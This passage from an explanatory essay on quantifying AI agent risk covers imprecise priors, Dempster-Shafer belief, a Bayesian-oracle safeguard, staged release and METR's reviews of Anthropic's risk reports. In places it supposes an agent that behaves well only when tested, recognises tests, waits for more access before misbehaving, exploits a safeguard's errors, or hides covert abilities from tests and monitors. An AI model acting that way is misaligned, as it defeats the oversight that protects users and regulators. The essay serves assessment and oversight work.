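Taking both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so it is foolish to refuse both. But the expected value of bet A runs from −$7.50 to $10, and that of bet B from −$5 to $12.50, so a regulator who applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both. A more permissive rule, which allows any choice that is best under some probability in the set, also permits refusing both. Elga concludes that no plausible rule for acting on ranges avoids the problem without making people behave as if they had exact credences.

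In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can choose reasonably. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga established his conclusion. A regulator who plans ahead can use maximin here. Taking both bets has a worst-case value of $5, which is higher than the worst case of taking one or neither. After taking bet A, the regulator also has good reason to take bet B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain gain.

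A drawback of this reply is that the same regulator, with the same beliefs, would refuse bet B if nobody had offered bet A. Elga's supporters find that strange. It seems acceptable for safety decisions, since a regulator often has good reason to judge a product together with others it has already approved. But the example shows that a regulator that uses worst cases should apply them to a whole policy, because applying them to one decision at a time could lead it to reject two products that offset each other's risks.

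### Learning that widens the range

Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference, objects that people with imprecise credences can become less certain merely by receiving information. His example uses a coin, and it also applies to the office agent. Suppose we know nothing about whether the agent will fail a certain task, so our credence in failure runs from 0 to 1. A colleague who knows the answer tosses a fair coin out of our sight, then says "match" if the coin landed heads and the agent fails, or if it landed tails and the agent passes. Otherwise the colleague says "no match".

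Before the colleague speaks, our credence in heads is exactly 1/2. If f is the probability of failure, then

P(heads | match) = 0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5(1 − f)) = f.

f could be anything from 0 to 1, so our new credence in heads could be too. If the colleague says "no match", the probability of heads is 1 − f, which also ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". We start with a credence of exactly 1/2, even though we know in advance that it will widen whatever the colleague says.

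A defender can answer that the colleague has tied the coin to a question we know nothing about, so our opinion about the coin should reflect that ignorance. A range also leaves out information that the full set contains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article stresses. After we hear "match", every probability in the set gives heads and failure the same value, but the two ranges don't show this. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes adding degrees of confidence in the probabilities themselves, so that the person's most considered opinion effectively doesn't dilate. But that brings back a prior over priors, which the set was meant to avoid.

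Ranges are also hard to score. A regulator who wants honest forecasts can use a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters expect to do best only by reporting their real credences. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, so a developer who reports a range may have an incentive to report a different one from the range it believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use this theorem to conclude that Joyce can't hold both that credences should be imprecise and that accuracy is what makes them rational.

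### Why a completely open set never learns

If every exact prior is hard to justify, an assessor might include all possible priors in the set. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the posterior probabilities then always range from 0 to 1, however much data arrives, because some prior in the set is extreme enough to outweigh the data.

The office agent, for example, had 200,000 clean sessions. If its true failure probability were 0.001 per session, the probability of that record would be about 10^−87. Most people would consider this overwhelming evidence against 0.001. But the set of all priors includes one that starts at odds of 10^100 to 1 in favour of 0.001, and after the test its odds are still about 10^13 to 1. For any larger test, the set contains a more extreme prior that would still favour 0.001 afterwards.

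The usual remedy is a set that is open about the next session but restricted in how stubborn its members can be. Walley proposed one that contains every Beta prior worth the same number s of imaginary observations, divided in any way between failures and passes. After k failures in n sessions, the chance that the next session fails lies between

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

With no data, the range runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2 and 200,000 clean sessions, its upper end falls to 1 in 100,000. The range narrows with more data, but someone has to choose s, which sets how fast it narrows, just as λ set the speed of learning in Carnap's rules. There are no sessions for q_u, so its range stays at 0 to 1 unless a defensible partial statement, like the 80% confidence used above, narrows it. CBI needs such a statement too, because if θ is zero, its worst-case confidence is zero after any number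 of tests.

### Belief and plausibility

A different approach separates how strongly the evidence supports a claim from how much room it leaves for the claim. Lohn illustrates it with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. We could give three different numbers for a star on the next roll:

- The belief in a star is 1/6, because we know of one star among six sides.
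- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have no star.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, if we assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

More generally, the plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its denial. Lohn recommends reporting three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that an event will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A forecast of 25% for a catastrophe could come from an expert with the numbers 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A policymaker might reasonably respond to the second by funding more research.

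If the office agent faced six equally common kinds of unseen situation, and engineers knew that it always fails in one and never fails in two others, they could say that it will fail in between 1/6 and 4/6 of the 40,000 unseen sessions. To estimate 1/3 instead, they would have to assume that the three kinds they understand are typical of the other three. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

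The approach gets harder to interpret when sources conflict. Suppose we consider one auditor 80% reliable and another 75% reliable. The first reports that the agent is careful everywhere, and the second reports that it isn't, so they can't both be reliable. The probability is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 that only the first is reliable, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 that only the second is, and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 that neither is. The standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the 0.6 probability that both are reliable and scales the rest up to sum to 1. The belief that the agent is careful everywhere is then 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the plausibility is (0.2 + 0.05) / 0.4 = 0.625.

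Dempster's rule scales up the belief that remains after conflicts are discarded, which can give absurd results when the conflict is severe, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one auditor is 99% sure that the agent's main weakness is payments and gives leaks 1%, while another is 99% sure that it is deletions and also gives leaks 1%. Leaks are the only possibility both auditors allow, so the rule gives them 100%, though both auditors thought them very unlikely. Lohn also warns against always treating belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability. They are most useful for describing one body of evidence, and a regulator should be wary of using them to combine the views of experts who strongly disagree.

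### A bound on harm from the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to each action that an AI system proposes. It considers a set of theories of the world that all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts of harm may give a figure that is far too low, because most of the others may predict less harm than the correct theory does. The highest forecast can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct theory's.

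Bengio and colleagues first narrow the set of theories to the plausible ones. They rank the theories by posterior probability and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If the true theory had a prior probability of P* and α is smaller than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by any plausible theory at any step. This result doesn't require the data to be independent.

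After the clean tests, the theory that the office agent is "careful everywhere" (q_u = 0.001) had a probability of about 86%, and the theory that it is "careful only on the kinds of task in the test set" (q_u = 0.5) had about 14%. The second theory had a prior of 10%, so if it is true, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Its 14% probability is well above that threshold, so the bound on q_u is 0.5, compared with a weighted average of 0.07 over both theories.

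The guarantee depends on the true theory having some prior weight. An assessor who gave no weight to the possibility that the agent is careful only in tests would get a bound of 0.001 from the same data, but would have no guarantee if the agent were in fact careful only in tests. The assessor must also choose α without knowing P*. With a prior spread evenly over a billion theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20 billion. With α that small, the plausible set is likely to include some theory that predicts disaster from almost any action.

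An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off on a small scale. A simulated agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent started with equal probabilities for 1,024 theories about the rewards. When α was close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the safeguard blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

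Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the posterior for realistic theories. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which also proposes a Bayesian predictor as a safeguard, recommends adding a margin to the user-set risk threshold to allow for approximation errors, and having the predictor abstain when it is very uncertain. Such a margin can't make up for a true theory that the prior left out.

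## Checking the estimate and deciding on it

A prior that excludes the truth can still produce a precise-looking estimate, so an assessor should check the estimate before anyone acts on it. One earlier estimate was that the office agent would fail seriously about 2,900 times a year in sessions of unseen kinds. It combined an unseen share, u, of 0.002 with an expected failure probability on unseen kinds of situation, q_u, of about 0.07.

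### Separating the data from the prior

The assessor should first write down where each input came from. The developer estimated u from the 400 kinds that appeared once in testing. The odds of six to one in favour of "careful everywhere" (q_u = 0.001) over "careful only on the kinds of task in the test set" (q_u = 0.5) came from the prior alone. The less favourable hypothesis has a probability of 1/7, so it contributes

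40,000 × 1/7 × 0.5 ≈ 2,857

of the 2,891 expected failures. Almost 99% of the estimate therefore depends on those odds.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly separates its claim about prior expectations from its claim about what alignment tests found, in its section on sabotage by AI models. Anthropic bases the prior expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model.

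Keeping the prior separate from the test evidence also helps prevent double counting. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million sessions of the tested kinds. With that prior, 200,000 sessions without a failure give a worst-case confidence of 98% that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. But if the engineer already knew about those sessions when giving the 90%, the assessor has used them twice and can defend only 90%.

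### Varying the prior and the kinds of situation

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs within a range a reasonable critic might defend. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the prior probability of general carelessness at 30%.

| Input | Range | Serious failures in a year from unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "careful only on the test set" | 1% to 30% | 330 to 8,600 |
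| q_u under that hypothesis | 0.1 to 0.9 | 610 to 5,200 |
| q_u if the agent is careful everywhere | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 2,900 to 3,000 |
| Unseen share u | 0.0017 to 0.0023 | 2,500 to 3,300 |

A better estimate of u would hardly help here, but evidence about how the agent behaves outside the test set could change the result by a factor of 26. Changing one input at a time can also understate the range. If the assessor changes the top two rows together, the estimate ranges from about 100 to about 15,500 failures.

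The assessor should also vary the definition of a kind. Adding the file type and language to the task and tools raised the number of unseen sessions from 40,000 to 900,000. The extra 860,000 involve a familiar task in an unfamiliar format or language. Under the coarser definition these sessions count as tested, and applying the bound of 15 in a million to them gives at most 13 serious failures. The assessor has to estimate their failure probability separately under the finer definition, and an estimate of 0.001 would give 860 serious failures.

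The gap arises because the coarser definition implicitly assumes that the agent handles a familiar task equally well in any format or language. About 3,000 clean sessions in new formats and languages would support a bound of 0.001, and justifying the lower figure would take many more. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, gives each situation its own estimate and uncertainty, which makes such differences easier to see.

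### What the prior predicts about existing data

An assessor can also check a prior's predictions against existing data. The statistician George Box recommended this in 1980, since a prior that makes the actual data very surprising probably needs revision. For the office agent, the assessor can use the developer's five earlier agents, whose failure rates on unseen kinds were all 0.02 or lower. A uniform prior gives each agent a 2% chance of such a low rate. If the rates are independent draws from that prior, the chance that all five are this low is about 3 in a billion. Under Jeffreys' prior it is about 6 in a million. Anyone who uses either prior for the office agent has to explain why they expect it to differ so much from the other five.

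The hypothesis that the agent is careful only on the test set is harder to check, because it also predicts a clean test record. But the assessor can check possible reasons for it. For example, engineers may have kept adjusting the agent until it passed those particular tests. In that case, it should have struggled with kinds of task that the test writers added after the last adjustment. If there were 20 such kinds and the agent had a 0.5 probability of failing the first session of each, its chance of passing all 20 first sessions would have been about one in a million.

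Another possible reason is that the agent recognises tests, in which case the late additions provide no evidence. An assessor who had split the original 10% equally between these two explanations would now favour general care by odds of twelve to one. The expected number of failures would fall from about 2,900 to about 1,600 without any new tests.

An assessor who changes a prior because it failed such a check has used the check's data to build the new prior, so those data can't also count as independent support for it.

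### Forecasts fixed before release

Data collected after release avoid this problem if the assessor wrote down a forecast beforehand, as OpenAI did for its rates of misbehaviour. Suppose the developer expects one serious failure in the first 1,000 unseen sessions, the regulator expects ten, and two occur. If failures are independent, the developer's forecast gave this result a probability of 0.184 and the regulator's gave it 0.0023. The logarithmic penalty, −ln p, is 1.7 for the developer and 6.1 for the regulator.

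The difference of 4.4 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is about 81. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the developer's by 81 to 1. Scoring forecasts this way is therefore the same calculation as updating on the outcome by Bayes' theorem.

One good forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster's stated uncertainty is reliable, but a regulator can learn more from 20. If the developer gives a 90% range for each of 20 failure rates, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true rate. If only 12 do, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because a calibrated forecaster with independent errors would do this badly in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 forecasts. Errors from a single release may share a cause, so a regulator should look for forecasts from several releases.

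The forecast also has to specify how people will look for failures. Anthropic first used an automated search to look for cybersecurity tests that had reached the real internet, and it missed the transcripts of the fourth incident. Anthropic found them only while assembling material for METR, which evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. To measure how much a search misses, the office agent's developer could plant 50 artificial failures in the agent's logs. If the search finds 40, it probably misses about a fifth of similar real ones.

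### A threshold for the decision

People who still disagree about q_u may nevertheless agree about the release. Suppose a session is worth $1 on average and a serious failure costs $100,000. The expected cost of failures then equals the benefit at one failure in 100,000 sessions, and the regulator adopts this as the limit for failures from unseen kinds. Those failures occur at a rate of u × q_u, so the agent meets the limit if

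q_u ≤ 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005.

An assessor who expects q_u to be 0.0002 and one who expects 0.004 differ by a factor of 20, but both should approve the release, so they don't have to agree on a whole distribution. The threshold falls if unseen situations are more common or failures do more harm. The last column applies the rule of three to sessions sampled at random from unseen kinds.

| u | Cost of a serious failure | Highest acceptable q_u | Clean sessions needed for 95% confidence |
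|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $100,000 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 0.004 | $100,000 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 0.002 | $1 million | 0.0005 | 6,000 |
| 0.004 | $1 million | 0.00025 | 12,000 |

The threshold also shows which disputes could change the decision. The five earlier agents had an average failure rate of 0.0055, just above the threshold of 0.005. Without the worst agent, the average is 0.0019, so the decision depends on whether that agent belongs in the reference class. If failures were ten times as bad, the threshold would be low enough that both averages would be far above it, and the decision would be the same with or without that agent.

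The developer and the regulator must also agree on what has to be below 0.005. At odds of six to one, there is an 86% chance that q_u is 0.001, but its expected value is 0.07. The expected value is the right quantity to compare with the threshold if the threshold was set by weighing expected harm against benefits, because it includes the 14% chance that q_u is much higher. A regulator who works with a set of priors can compare the highest expected value that any of them gives with the same threshold.

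Lee and colleagues include threshold-based decisions among their reusable patterns for safety cases. They also note that developers often judge an AI system against an existing human or automated system that nobody has formally certified. If the limit for the office agent is the error rate of human assistants, someone has to measure that rate too.

A limit offers little protection if the developer can move it after seeing the estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading AI companies to change a limit, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending.

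### Staged release

If the developer can't find 600 suitable sessions before release, it can release the agent to a few customers and expand as evidence accumulates. The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says that justifying priors strong enough for the reliability people now want is an unsolved problem. A staged release needs less confidence at the start, because the assessor only has to justify the next stage.

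Peter Bishop and colleagues formalised this idea for self-driving cars and called it "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period. Each period of safe operation then tightens the bound for the next period.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the agent can never fail seriously, perhaps because of barriers outside the model, and knows nothing about its failure probability q otherwise. After n clean sessions, the chance that the next m are also clean is

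[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

The assessor looks for the value of q that makes this lowest. A very high q would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure in the next stage, so the worst value lies in between. For long runs, the result depends only on θ and the ratio of m to n. With θ = 0.9, the limits are:

| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of any serious failure | Highest expected number of serious failures |
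|---|---|---|
| Equal to the clean record so far | 2.6% | 0.04 |
| 10 times the clean record | 7.3% | 0.4 |
| 100 times the clean record | 9.5% | 3.9 |

A developer that starts with 1,000 clean customer sessions and doubles the total at each stage would reach 20 million in 15 stages. Releasing the agent gradually doesn't make it safer, so the chance that it eventually fails can still be as high as 10%, but people can stop a bad agent early. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would cause about 20,000 serious failures in a full year of use, whereas in a staged release people would probably stop it within a few thousand sessions.

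A rule that stops the release after a failure still allows the first failure, and nobody can undo a leak of medical records. Spending limits and restricted access to files can reduce the damage. The rule also depends on people noticing the failure in time. If the number of weekly sessions doubles every week and nobody notices a leak for four weeks, the agent will be running 16 times as many sessions a week by then.

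Early stages may also leave out the dangerous situations. A situation that occurs in one session in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a stage of 10,000 sessions. A pilot in spring will not include year-end payroll, and volunteers may avoid risky tasks. An agent that is waiting for more access before it misbehaves could pass every early stage.

Human supervision makes the record harder to interpret. If a manager blocks a payment during an early stage, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a car's safety monitor, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the alternative from the log. The office agent's developer should therefore record what the agent proposed and count a dangerous proposal as a failure even if the manager stopped it.

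### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies and reviewers already have to judge such estimates. In its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in a way that contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

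Anthropic divides the risk into harm from three types of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each type, it multiplies the probability by the expected harm and by the fraction of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Misalignment that appears only in contexts that testing missed corresponds to the office agent's failures in unseen kinds of situations.

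Some of the support comes from testing the models and monitoring their use inside the company. Anthropic also appeals to experience with earlier models and with models it deliberately trained to be misaligned. That experience is relevant only if the new models are similar enough to those, which is a judgement about a reference class. For context-dependent misalignment, Mowshowitz finds little support apart from such experience, but thinks the conclusion is probably true.

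The claims also depend on one another. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of them would fail if its models were better at acting covertly than it believes. Suppose a test and a monitor would each miss a dangerous model 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.25% of the time. But if there is a 4% chance that the model has covert abilities that neither can detect, both miss it at least 4% of the time. When a sensitivity analysis varies an assumption, it should therefore change all the claims that rely on it.

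Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling, which covers eight routes to catastrophe, is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that having answers to eight dangers chosen in advance is little evidence about unexpected ones. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's argument adds up to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because of its increased uncertainty. Allowing for mistakes in the argument is reasonable, but without probabilities a reader can't tell how large the allowance is or whether it would change a decision.

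In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers relied on Anthropic's account of the evidence, so they checked its reasoning but did not independently measure the risk.

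In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low" but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

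In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can therefore agree about the overall risk and still disagree about whether a threshold has been reached, especially if what the threshold measures is hard to quantify.

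METR had extensive access to private data for that work, but readers could check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Where secrecy is justified, a company could at least publish its threshold and how much the result changes under other assumptions.

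### Questions for a reviewer

METR assessed the rigour of the February argument and the adequacy of its information separately from whether it agreed with the rating. A reviewer of any safety estimate can do the same by asking:

- Which parts of the number would have changed if the tests had gone differently?
- Who supplied the other parts, and had they already seen the test results?
- What would the number be under the least favourable prior, and the least favourable definition of a kind, that an informed critic would defend?
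- How well would the same prior have predicted the record of earlier systems?
- At what value of q_u would the decision change, and did someone set the limit before seeing the estimate?
- Which forecasts has the developer registered, and what fraction of real failures would its search find?
- What happens after the first failure, and could the people affected recover from it?
- Which of the answers can someone outside the company check?
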